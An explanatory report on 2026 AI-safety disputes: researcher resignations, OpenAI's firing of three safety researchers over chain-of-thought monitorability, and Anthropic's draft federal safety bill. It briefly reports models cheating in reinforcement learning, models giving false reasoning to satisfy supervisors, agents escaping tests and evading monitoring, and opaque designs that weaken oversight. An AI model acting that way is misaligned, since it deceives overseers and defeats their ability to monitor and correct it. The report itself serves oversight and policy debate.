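Coxon was repeating what more senior people had already said. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's safety culture in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's post passed 100 million within days.

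Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, and his resignation drew about a million views in two days. He planned to write poetry. In his letter, quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, he wrote that "the world is in peril", not only from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", he wrote, but he did not say which values or actions he meant. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that he did not say specifically why he was leaving.

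Anthropic could hardly have answered the letter, because Sharma had not named a decision for it to defend or reverse. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay in the *New York Times* about its plans for advertising and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Her warning was also partly about the future, but readers could compare OpenAI's later use of advertisements with what she had feared.

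The largest collective warning came in July 2026, when employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted the option of a pause in case it became necessary, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

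The letter was only partly a protest against management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employer's help makes a petition easier to sign and more likely to become policy, but it also makes the number of signatures a weaker measure of how many employees were prepared to oppose management.

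### What followed inside the companies

After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a *New York Times* report that *The Irish Times* republished. Six of the dozen AI company employees who spoke to *The New York Times* said that staff were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards were ready.

Two days after Coxon's post, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people considering resigning to think about the influence they would have if they stayed. The group had begun as an informal project, and staff at several companies had been meeting since the Hugging Face attack in July. Coxon's resignation therefore probably brought people to an existing effort.

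On 12 September Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words that called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. The executives had started to say such things before Coxon's resignation, although news reports placed these statements after it. Altman had spoken in July of a need to slow down, and two days before Coxon posted, Pachocki had written in favour of voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

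Coxon most likely affected when the executives made their statements and how many people noticed, but it is harder to argue that he changed the executives' minds. A company also gives up little by saying that everyone should slow down if it can keep going until its rivals agree. The Irish Times article reports that companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed on a pause. That is a real obstacle, but it also gives them a convenient reason to continue.

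### Congress and the New York City hearing

Within about two days of the resignation, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Independent Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A week later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described renewed interest in several existing proposals. One, from a House Democrat and a House Republican, would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" that lets a person turn them off.

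Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. In the part of their letter that Axios quoted, they based their case on the recent break-ins by AI agents rather than on the resignations. Coxon's resignation may have made them more hopeful of a vote, but they chose evidence that other members of Congress could look up.

The House was about to recess until after the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that it would not act first. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". In early October the Associated Press still described Congress as inactive on AI, so the immediate result in Washington was mostly letters and speeches.

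The New York City Council moved faster, and its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also gave evidence by video. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Musk's AI company did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

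The council was considering several bills that would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines their reports led to, require an outside body to validate some AI systems before use in the city, and let people harmed by AI sue its developers in certain circumstances. Menin also wanted a kill switch, which Coxon said might help in the short term but would not be enough. A city has limited power over technology developed elsewhere, but a financial reward could matter to insiders wherever they work, as it seems to have done in the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied.

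Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and did not think it mattered "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%", since none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But Dwyer had added that developers should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. This was more useful to the public than a percentage would have been, because people can now ask OpenAI to produce that case for each new model and compare it with what Hubinger said about the lack of a plan at Anthropic.

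### The Axios report of 24 November

In late November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Its sources, again anonymous, were more than two dozen people with knowledge of the internal discussions. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. A middle option was to keep the models for internal use.

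According to Infobae, the sources described two technical problems. More capable models were getting better at cheating in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. The newest models were also harder to monitor, because they wrote out less of their reasoning and sometimes gave false reasoning to satisfy the people supervising them.

Both companies replied, partly confirming the story. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve safety, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe. Neither company had decided on a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6.2 a week earlier.

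This anonymous report was much stronger than the one about Q*. More than two dozen sources are less likely than two to be wrong about whether a debate is taking place, and neither company seems to have denied the debate. Outsiders still could not judge how bad the problem was. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, noted that the report gave no comparable measurements of how monitorability had changed or of when the safeguards had failed.

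Some related evidence was already public. METR, the evaluator that had studied the Hugging Face attack, reported on 22 October that agents could have evaded OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI said it had since fixed most of the flaws, but METR had not checked the repairs. An outside evaluator could test the sources' claim in a similar way if the companies gave it their latest models and the results of the same monitoring tests on older ones.

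### Whether the reaction was a panic

The charge of panic depends on how alarmed people were as well as on the evidence. The figure most often cited for Coxon is the post's view count, which passed 150 million. A view shows only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and that person may have been frightened, amused or unconvinced.

The polls from 2026 that Lichtenberg collected mostly concern data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% opposed a data centre near them. Public opinion had turned in February and March, about six months before Coxon resigned. People who already disliked the industry may have been more willing to listen to him. These polls do not measure fear of extinction,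 so they cannot show that he increased it.

Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation for the size of the response. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, a claim can seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the reach of Coxon's post is no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Hinton.

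Much of the reaction was proportionate. By September the public knew that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real companies, and that named researchers did not claim to have a reliable way to control much more capable systems. These facts justify hearings, outside testing and better protection for insiders, which would be worth considering even if the chance of extinction were tiny, but they do not support a confident belief that everyone will be dead by 2030. Some headlines encouraged that belief by turning what Coxon said his colleagues feared could happen into a prediction of his own.

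Violence would be a more serious consequence than exaggerated belief. Altman's home in San Francisco was attacked twice in one week in early April 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed the attacks as a sign of growing resentment of AI. Altman wrote afterwards that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". The attacks are weak evidence that warnings about extinction lead to violence, because they came five months before Coxon's resignation and resentment can have other causes, such as the loss of jobs.

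### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Whittaker and other critics also worry that dramatic warnings draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various risks concerned them.

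Headlines about catastrophe made study participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about these immediate risks than about extinction.

The experiments measured opinions after people had read some headlines, so they could not show the effect of one story dominating the news for weeks. They also tested members of the public, but distraction may matter most in newsrooms and legislatures, where time is limited. A committee that spends its only hearing of the month on superintelligence cannot use it to investigate chatbots that flirt with children. Hawley worked on both, which suggests that a determined senator can, but he is only one example.

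### What to ask about a warning

A few questions help to separate a warning that somebody can check from one that people can only believe or reject:

- Does it describe something that has happened? Kokotajlo's claim about a test of GPT-4 in India did, and Microsoft had to correct its denial. Sharma's "peril" did not refer to any event.
- Did the person see it, or hear about it from someone else? The two sources for the Q* story may have read the letter or only known of it. Reuters' readers could not tell.
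- What record would settle the matter, and who has it? Test results could show whether new models hide their reasoning more than old ones do. No record could settle Hubinger's 10%.
- Could the company give a specific denial? It can deny that it skipped a particular safety review and show the paperwork. It cannot do much about an accusation that it is gambling with people's lives.
- When would a forecast turn out to be wrong? Coxon gave a date when he said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But he did not define "out of control", and "could" would leave him right whatever happened.

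## The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon chose to leave Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. All three deny it. Korbak and Balesni believe they were dismissed for pressing safety concerns, and Wang said OpenAI's reasons did not add up.

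OpenAI dismissed the researchers after an investigation into a leak about the internal design of its models, which the company treats as a trade secret. They had been arguing that some designs would make AI harder to supervise and that companies should agree not to use them.

### Why a model's written reasoning matters

A language model produces each new token by passing text through a fixed number of processing layers, which limits how much work it can do per token. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate step, reads that step back in and continues from there. People or other software can check the resulting chain of thought for signs that the model is cheating or planning something it should not.

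In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) called it good luck that models' reasoning can be monitored. He argued that models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and are bad at leaving things out, even when told to. He also named several ways to lose this advantage, including designs that let a model reason without words.

OpenAI took much the same view in its published research. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explained that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues, proposed ways to measure monitorability. Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Mia Glaese, now its vice president of research and safety.

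The disputed design is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The model sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more work per token and needs to write down fewer steps. The results passed between loops are numbers, which nobody can read as they would a sentence.

Recurrent depth also has benefits. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which models with this looped design matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. The design can also make a model harder to copy, because it leaves less written reasoning for competitors to train their own cheaper models on.

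Researchers have published work on looped models, so the general idea is not secret. A competitor would still want to know whether OpenAI used looping in its best model, how much, and how well it worked, because the answers could save months of expensive experiments. Safety researchers need some of the same facts, because they cannot write a useful rule against opaque designs without deciding how much looping is too much. Companies also have little reason to follow such a rule unless their competitors do too. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that an industry standard would need "thoughtful technical specifications".

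### The proposals of summer 2026

Korbak and Balesni had worked on the problem before either joined OpenAI. In July 2025, as lead authors, they published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that called the ability to read a model's reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. About forty researchers from competing companies and outside groups put their names to it. Pachocki and Wang were among them, as was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

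The fullest account of what happened next is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki.

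By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

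Conversations between OpenAI and Redwood Research were not unusual. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed an OpenAI report on a training mistake that let the software scoring a model's work also see the model's chain of thought. The reviewer thanked many OpenAI staff for discussing it and credited Greenblatt with a substantial contribution.

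OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt took part in the inquiry, and the two men communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Within OpenAI, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access.

### From the Astra story to the dismissals

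On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used recurrent depth. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. He also wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI released Astra two days later and disclosed that, when the model tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Greenblatt wrote on X that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki conceding that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for reasons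 he thought did not depend on changes in design.

The public would therefore have learned of the safety problem without the leak, though perhaps not of one possible cause. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Altman on 9 September whether OpenAI had assessed how "opaque recurrence" would affect oversight. He cited a public post by Korbak for the statement that Astra was "less monitorable". OpenAI has not publicly complained about that post.

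Within weeks of The Information's story, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to delete automatically.

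About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. A guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building.

Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies being the source of any leak to The Information. He told the *Journal* that he takes confidentiality "very seriously" and never gives reporters that kind of information. His denial doesn't cover what OpenAI's staff told him, but the three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI has published no evidence that the leaked details went from any of them to Greenblatt, or from him to The Information, and someone else may have been the source.

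Some retellings simplified the case. The *Journal* reported that "some of the researchers" had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, wrote that all three researchers' chats used them. The Hans India's headline, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, gave the same reason for all three dismissals, although OpenAI had given Wang a quite different one.

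### The reason OpenAI gave each of them

The *Journal* first reported the dismissals on 2 October. OpenAI confirmed them but did not disclose what information it was worried about, how much there was or who had received it, according to ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*, an Israeli report. On 8 October the researchers posted their own accounts and a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced in full.

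| | What OpenAI told the researcher | The researcher's answer | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He broke trust by communicating with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details of what he had done wrong | What he wrote in messages that no longer exist |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | What the permission covered, and whether he removed enough |
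| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | How often she opened the inbox, and what she read |

OpenAI's case against Wang is the hardest to follow. After Wang gave her account, a spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company did not object to the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the contents, but it has not said so, and Wang says she did not share them with anyone.

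Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI cited their disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason. Its objection is understandable, because an employer cannot check what an employee told an outsider if the messages are automatically deleted. But many people in the industry use disappearing messages to protect themselves in case someone steals their phone, and Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice". The missing messages might have shown a leak or cleared both men, so their absence is not evidence of either.

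OpenAI also says that the public has heard only part of the story, and its statement described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. If that is true, much of the argument about Signal and METR doesn't address why they were dismissed.

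OpenAI has decent reasons not to publish more. Employers normally keep personnel matters private, and it could hardly describe a leaked secret without confirming it. But neither reason explains why the researchers themselves received no written account of what they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI could have told each of them in confidence which rule it thought they had broken, and in which conversation or document. Its lawyers may have advised against writing anything down in case of a lawsuit, but without a written account the researchers had no specific accusation to answer.

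### The threats OpenAI has to guard against

OpenAI's fear of spies is well founded. On 30 September, the day before the dismissals, the company found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with planting it, according to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed source code or model weights.

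OpenAI examined the researchers' phones about a week before the device was discovered, so the device cannot explain why it did so. The device may have affected managers' willingness to accept risk on 1 October.

An earlier case shows how an employee can take secrets without breaking into anything. In 2024 prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of copying the company's files into a notes app, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to his own account. A Chinese firm was secretly paying him $14,800 a month, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). Another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge to make him appear to be in California while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

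OpenAI had also been hacked. Its leaders told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker had not reached customers' data and had no ties to a foreign government, according to the Hungarian article *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (Portfolio, 2024). Some employees had feared that China was trying to steal the company's technology.

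Designs are especially hard to protect. Stealing a model's weights requires copying enormous files, but one person can reveal a useful design choice in a short conversation, and the company cannot take it back. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its October agreement with METR, telling staff to share information with METR's people but excluding "model architectures", which it said had a high risk of leaking. This exclusion makes it harder to argue that OpenAI invented its worry about designs as an excuse.

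All this justifies a leak investigation and strict rules about designs, but it is not evidence that Korbak, Balesni or Wang broke those rules. OpenAI has not accused them of working for a competitor or a foreign government.

### Whether they lost their jobs for raising concerns

Korbak wrote that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, and that he believed it had dismissed him for those warnings. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", according to Associated Press (2026). He later seemed less certain, saying after the *Journal*'s article that part of him wished the explanation was just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

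OpenAI denied that the decisions were related to safety concerns, and some evidence supports the denial. Pachocki had signed the 2025 paper, and the researchers wrote in their letter that board members and executives had supported Balesni's work. OpenAI also told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR, but in late October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood.

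None of this rules out retaliation. A company can support a view in public and still lose patience with employees who keep pressing it, especially after a leak on the same subject. Agreeing with a letter also requires nothing of a company until it has to turn down a cheaper and more capable design. Whistleblower advocates criticized the timing in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). They pointed out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. In their view, OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for allegedly doing so. This criticism fits Korbak's case better than Wang's, and a company can promise evaluators access without letting each employee decide what to hand over.

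The best test of OpenAI's explanation would be how it treated people who had done the same things but were not prominent advocates. Investigators questioned others besides these three. The explanation would look weak if some of the others had also discussed work with outsiders on Signal and kept their jobs, and much stronger if everyone who had done so lost their job. When Google parted with Timnit Gebru in 2020, her colleagues could say from experience that the company seldom enforced its review rules so strictly. Nobody has published a comparable account of how OpenAI enforces its messaging rules.

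### Fear among the staff who stayed

The evidence of a chilling effect comes mainly from the three researchers. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. According to Financial Express, the three wrote in their letter that people at OpenAI no longer knew which activities the company allowed, and that "fear and unclear rules" would weaken safety work. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". She also said managers or colleagues were spreading vague rumours to discredit them, but named no one.

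These are second-hand reports from people with a grievance. No current employee appears to have confirmed them under their own name, but frightened employees would be unlikely to. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's secrecy about its reasons could frighten other employees even if the dismissals were fair. If OpenAI had shown that someone sent a design document to an outsider, colleagues would know not to do that. They know only that the case involved Signal, METR and an inbox, so a cautious employee may avoid talking to evaluators at all. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling its staff exactly what they may do, without discussing the three researchers.

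### Aschenbrenner in 2024 and a safety executive in January 2026

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over an alleged leak once before. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and that it was not clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. After the 2023 hack he had warned the company's leaders that they were doing too little to keep foreign spies out, and he blamed his dismissal on that warning. OpenAI said it had appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure.

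Aschenbrenner's case is very like Balesni's. Each man shared a document he considered harmless with outside researchers, and the public cannot read either document. If Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni had annoyed the company, it was for nearly opposite reasons, because Aschenbrenner thought its security was too weak, while Korbak and Balesni thought it was sharing too little with investigators. OpenAI had two and a half years between the cases to write clearer rules about such documents. If it did, the three researchers' complaint about unclear rules suggests that some staff had not understood them.

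In the other disputed case, which did not involve leaks, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president in charge of product policy, in January 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, but OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

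Raising concerns is a large part of a safety employee's job, so almost anyone who leaves OpenAI's safety teams will have criticised something. The fact that dismissed employees had been critics is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI finds a fault in each critic and dismisses them for it. Judging whether critics are at greater risk would require knowing how many others had raised concerns and kept their jobs.

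### The questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. Constantin reported that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted a promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who shared safety information.

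The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside group. This defence is slightly awkward because the researchers say they shared nothing they weren't supposed to. They are whistleblowers in a broad sense, because they raised concerns about a danger with senior people at OpenAI, but that doesn't settle whether the law would protect them.

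Casar's group gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. As members of the minority, they could not compel a reply, and none appears to have become public. Neither side has published a document that establishes what happened.

### Rules that would have settled the dispute

The researchers wrote that OpenAI was making up its procedures as it went along during the Hugging Face inquiry. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. A few fairly ordinary ones would have made much of this case possible to decide:

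- **Subjects.** The company lists what each employee may discuss with an evaluator and what is off limits, as Anthropic did in outline with METR.
- **Channels.** Staff use a system that keeps a copy of every message for a fixed period, and the evaluator keeps its own copy.
- **Documents.** A named manager approves each document before it leaves the company and saves the approved version.
- **Accusations.** An employee gets a written account of the alleged breach and can answer it before someone who was not involved in the investigation.

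Under these rules, OpenAI could have shown that Korbak knew which channel to use and chose another. Balesni could have asked a reviewer to compare the proposal he sent to Greenblatt with the version his manager had approved. The reviewer could have been a retired judge bound to secrecy, so neither side would have had to publish a trade secret. Reviewing Wang's case would have required the email system's access records and her requests to the IT department, which OpenAI presumably has.

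A complete ban on discussing designs would be simpler to enforce, but it could stop employees from telling an evaluator that the next model may be much harder to supervise. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by measuring a design's effect without learning how it works. The tests released with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could help. In one type, researchers alter the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a person or program reading the model's reasoning can tell that the change affected its answer. An evaluator that ran the same tests on each new model could warn of a fall in monitorability without knowing anything about loops.

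However, such a test can't be run until a model exists, and by then the company may have spent a fortune training it. Balesni and Greenblatt wanted companies to rule out opaque designs before that point. That would require at least a few outsiders to know what a company planned to build, and the company to trust them to keep it secret.

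## Anthropic's leaked draft bill, October 2026

About two weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. The story appeared on Friday 16 October 2026 and cited three people with knowledge of the effort, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

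Anthropic said the bill was a legal version of its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals it had published in June. Readers could therefore compare the company's public proposals with what it was asking Congress to pass.

### How the draft would work

Frontier developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. If a model seemed dangerous enough to stop, the draft set out several steps:

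1. An independent evaluator registered with Commerce reviews the developer and its models from time to time. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. Commerce can then ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, but has to make its own detailed case.
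4. A judge decides whether to halt the model's development, release or use inside the company.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic took the numbers from California law.

The draft would also preempt state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That would displace most of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed in 2025 while saying it preferred federal rules. The draft would preserve state laws on child safety and whistleblowers and the ordinary right to sue for damages, but states could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

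### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Both proposals use the same casualty and damage figures, give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and stop other federal agencies from using that danger as grounds to suspend a model. They differ mainly on who can act and who can change the rules later.

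| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | A judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce, whose order the developer can then challenge |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's control | The same, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
| Evaluators | Certify themselves and register | Need a licence and must show they are independent of the industry |
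| Later rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety plans and evaluators |
| State rules | Preempted in three areas, and states cannot suspend a model | Preempted in the same three areas |

The first difference matters most in an emergency. Under FRONTIER, Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Commerce would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and Commerce would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A model could therefore be offline while Commerce and the developer argued, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would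 stay in use until a judge acted.

The 72-hour deadlines also differ slightly. Under FRONTIER, the 72 hours start when an evaluator determines that a model poses an imminent risk. If CNA describes the draft correctly, its 72 hours start only when the evaluator finishes the assessment, so an evaluator that found something alarming halfway through could wait until the end.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has weaknesses. It counts a model's risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, and it lets officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers.

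### The critics' case

Politico's story made the draft's text public, and people reacted over the weekend. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed, wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would leave people less protected than they are under existing law. He argued that the bill would take away the states' power to stop a model and replace it with a federal power that would be very hard to use.

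The draft supports much of this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the bill's instruction that the court decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Courts often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under the draft a judge who might know little about AI would have to settle a technical dispute quickly and from scratch. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Calvin objected that the draft had no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

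That last objection is a little overstated, because Commerce would already have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties, and the judge could hardly overlook that. But in a close case, an instruction that lists only the drawbacks of acting would favour the developer.

Calvin's broader claim, that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, depends on what state courts would otherwise do. Eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order halting further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place, according to thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The draft would remove a real power if courts are willing to grant such orders, but if they aren't, the narrow federal route it adds would still be an improvement. Calvin wrote only that the draft "likely" made an order harder to get.

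Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, argued that the draft did not meet the standard Anthropic had promised in its June framework, which said Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. He has a point about the power to block a model. In June Anthropic wanted that power to cover any "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, but the draft required the harm to be imminent. The framework also named four kinds of catastrophic risk, according to Quartz (2026), and the draft's grounds for blocking a model omit the fourth, AI that speeds up the development of more AI. Hashim found, however, that other parts of the draft dealt with that risk.

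Bores and Calvin had both worked on state laws that the draft would largely displace, so they had a stake in the argument. They also knew those laws unusually well, and anyone could check their claims against the text.

The number of critical articles makes the criticism look more independent than it was. Mowshowitz called the bill unacceptable on thezvi the day after the leak, but said he was at a conference and had not had time to read it, so he relied on people who had. Hashim quoted the draft directly but took two of his main points from Calvin and Charlie Bullock, and other news stories then cited Hashim.

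### Bullock's more favourable reading

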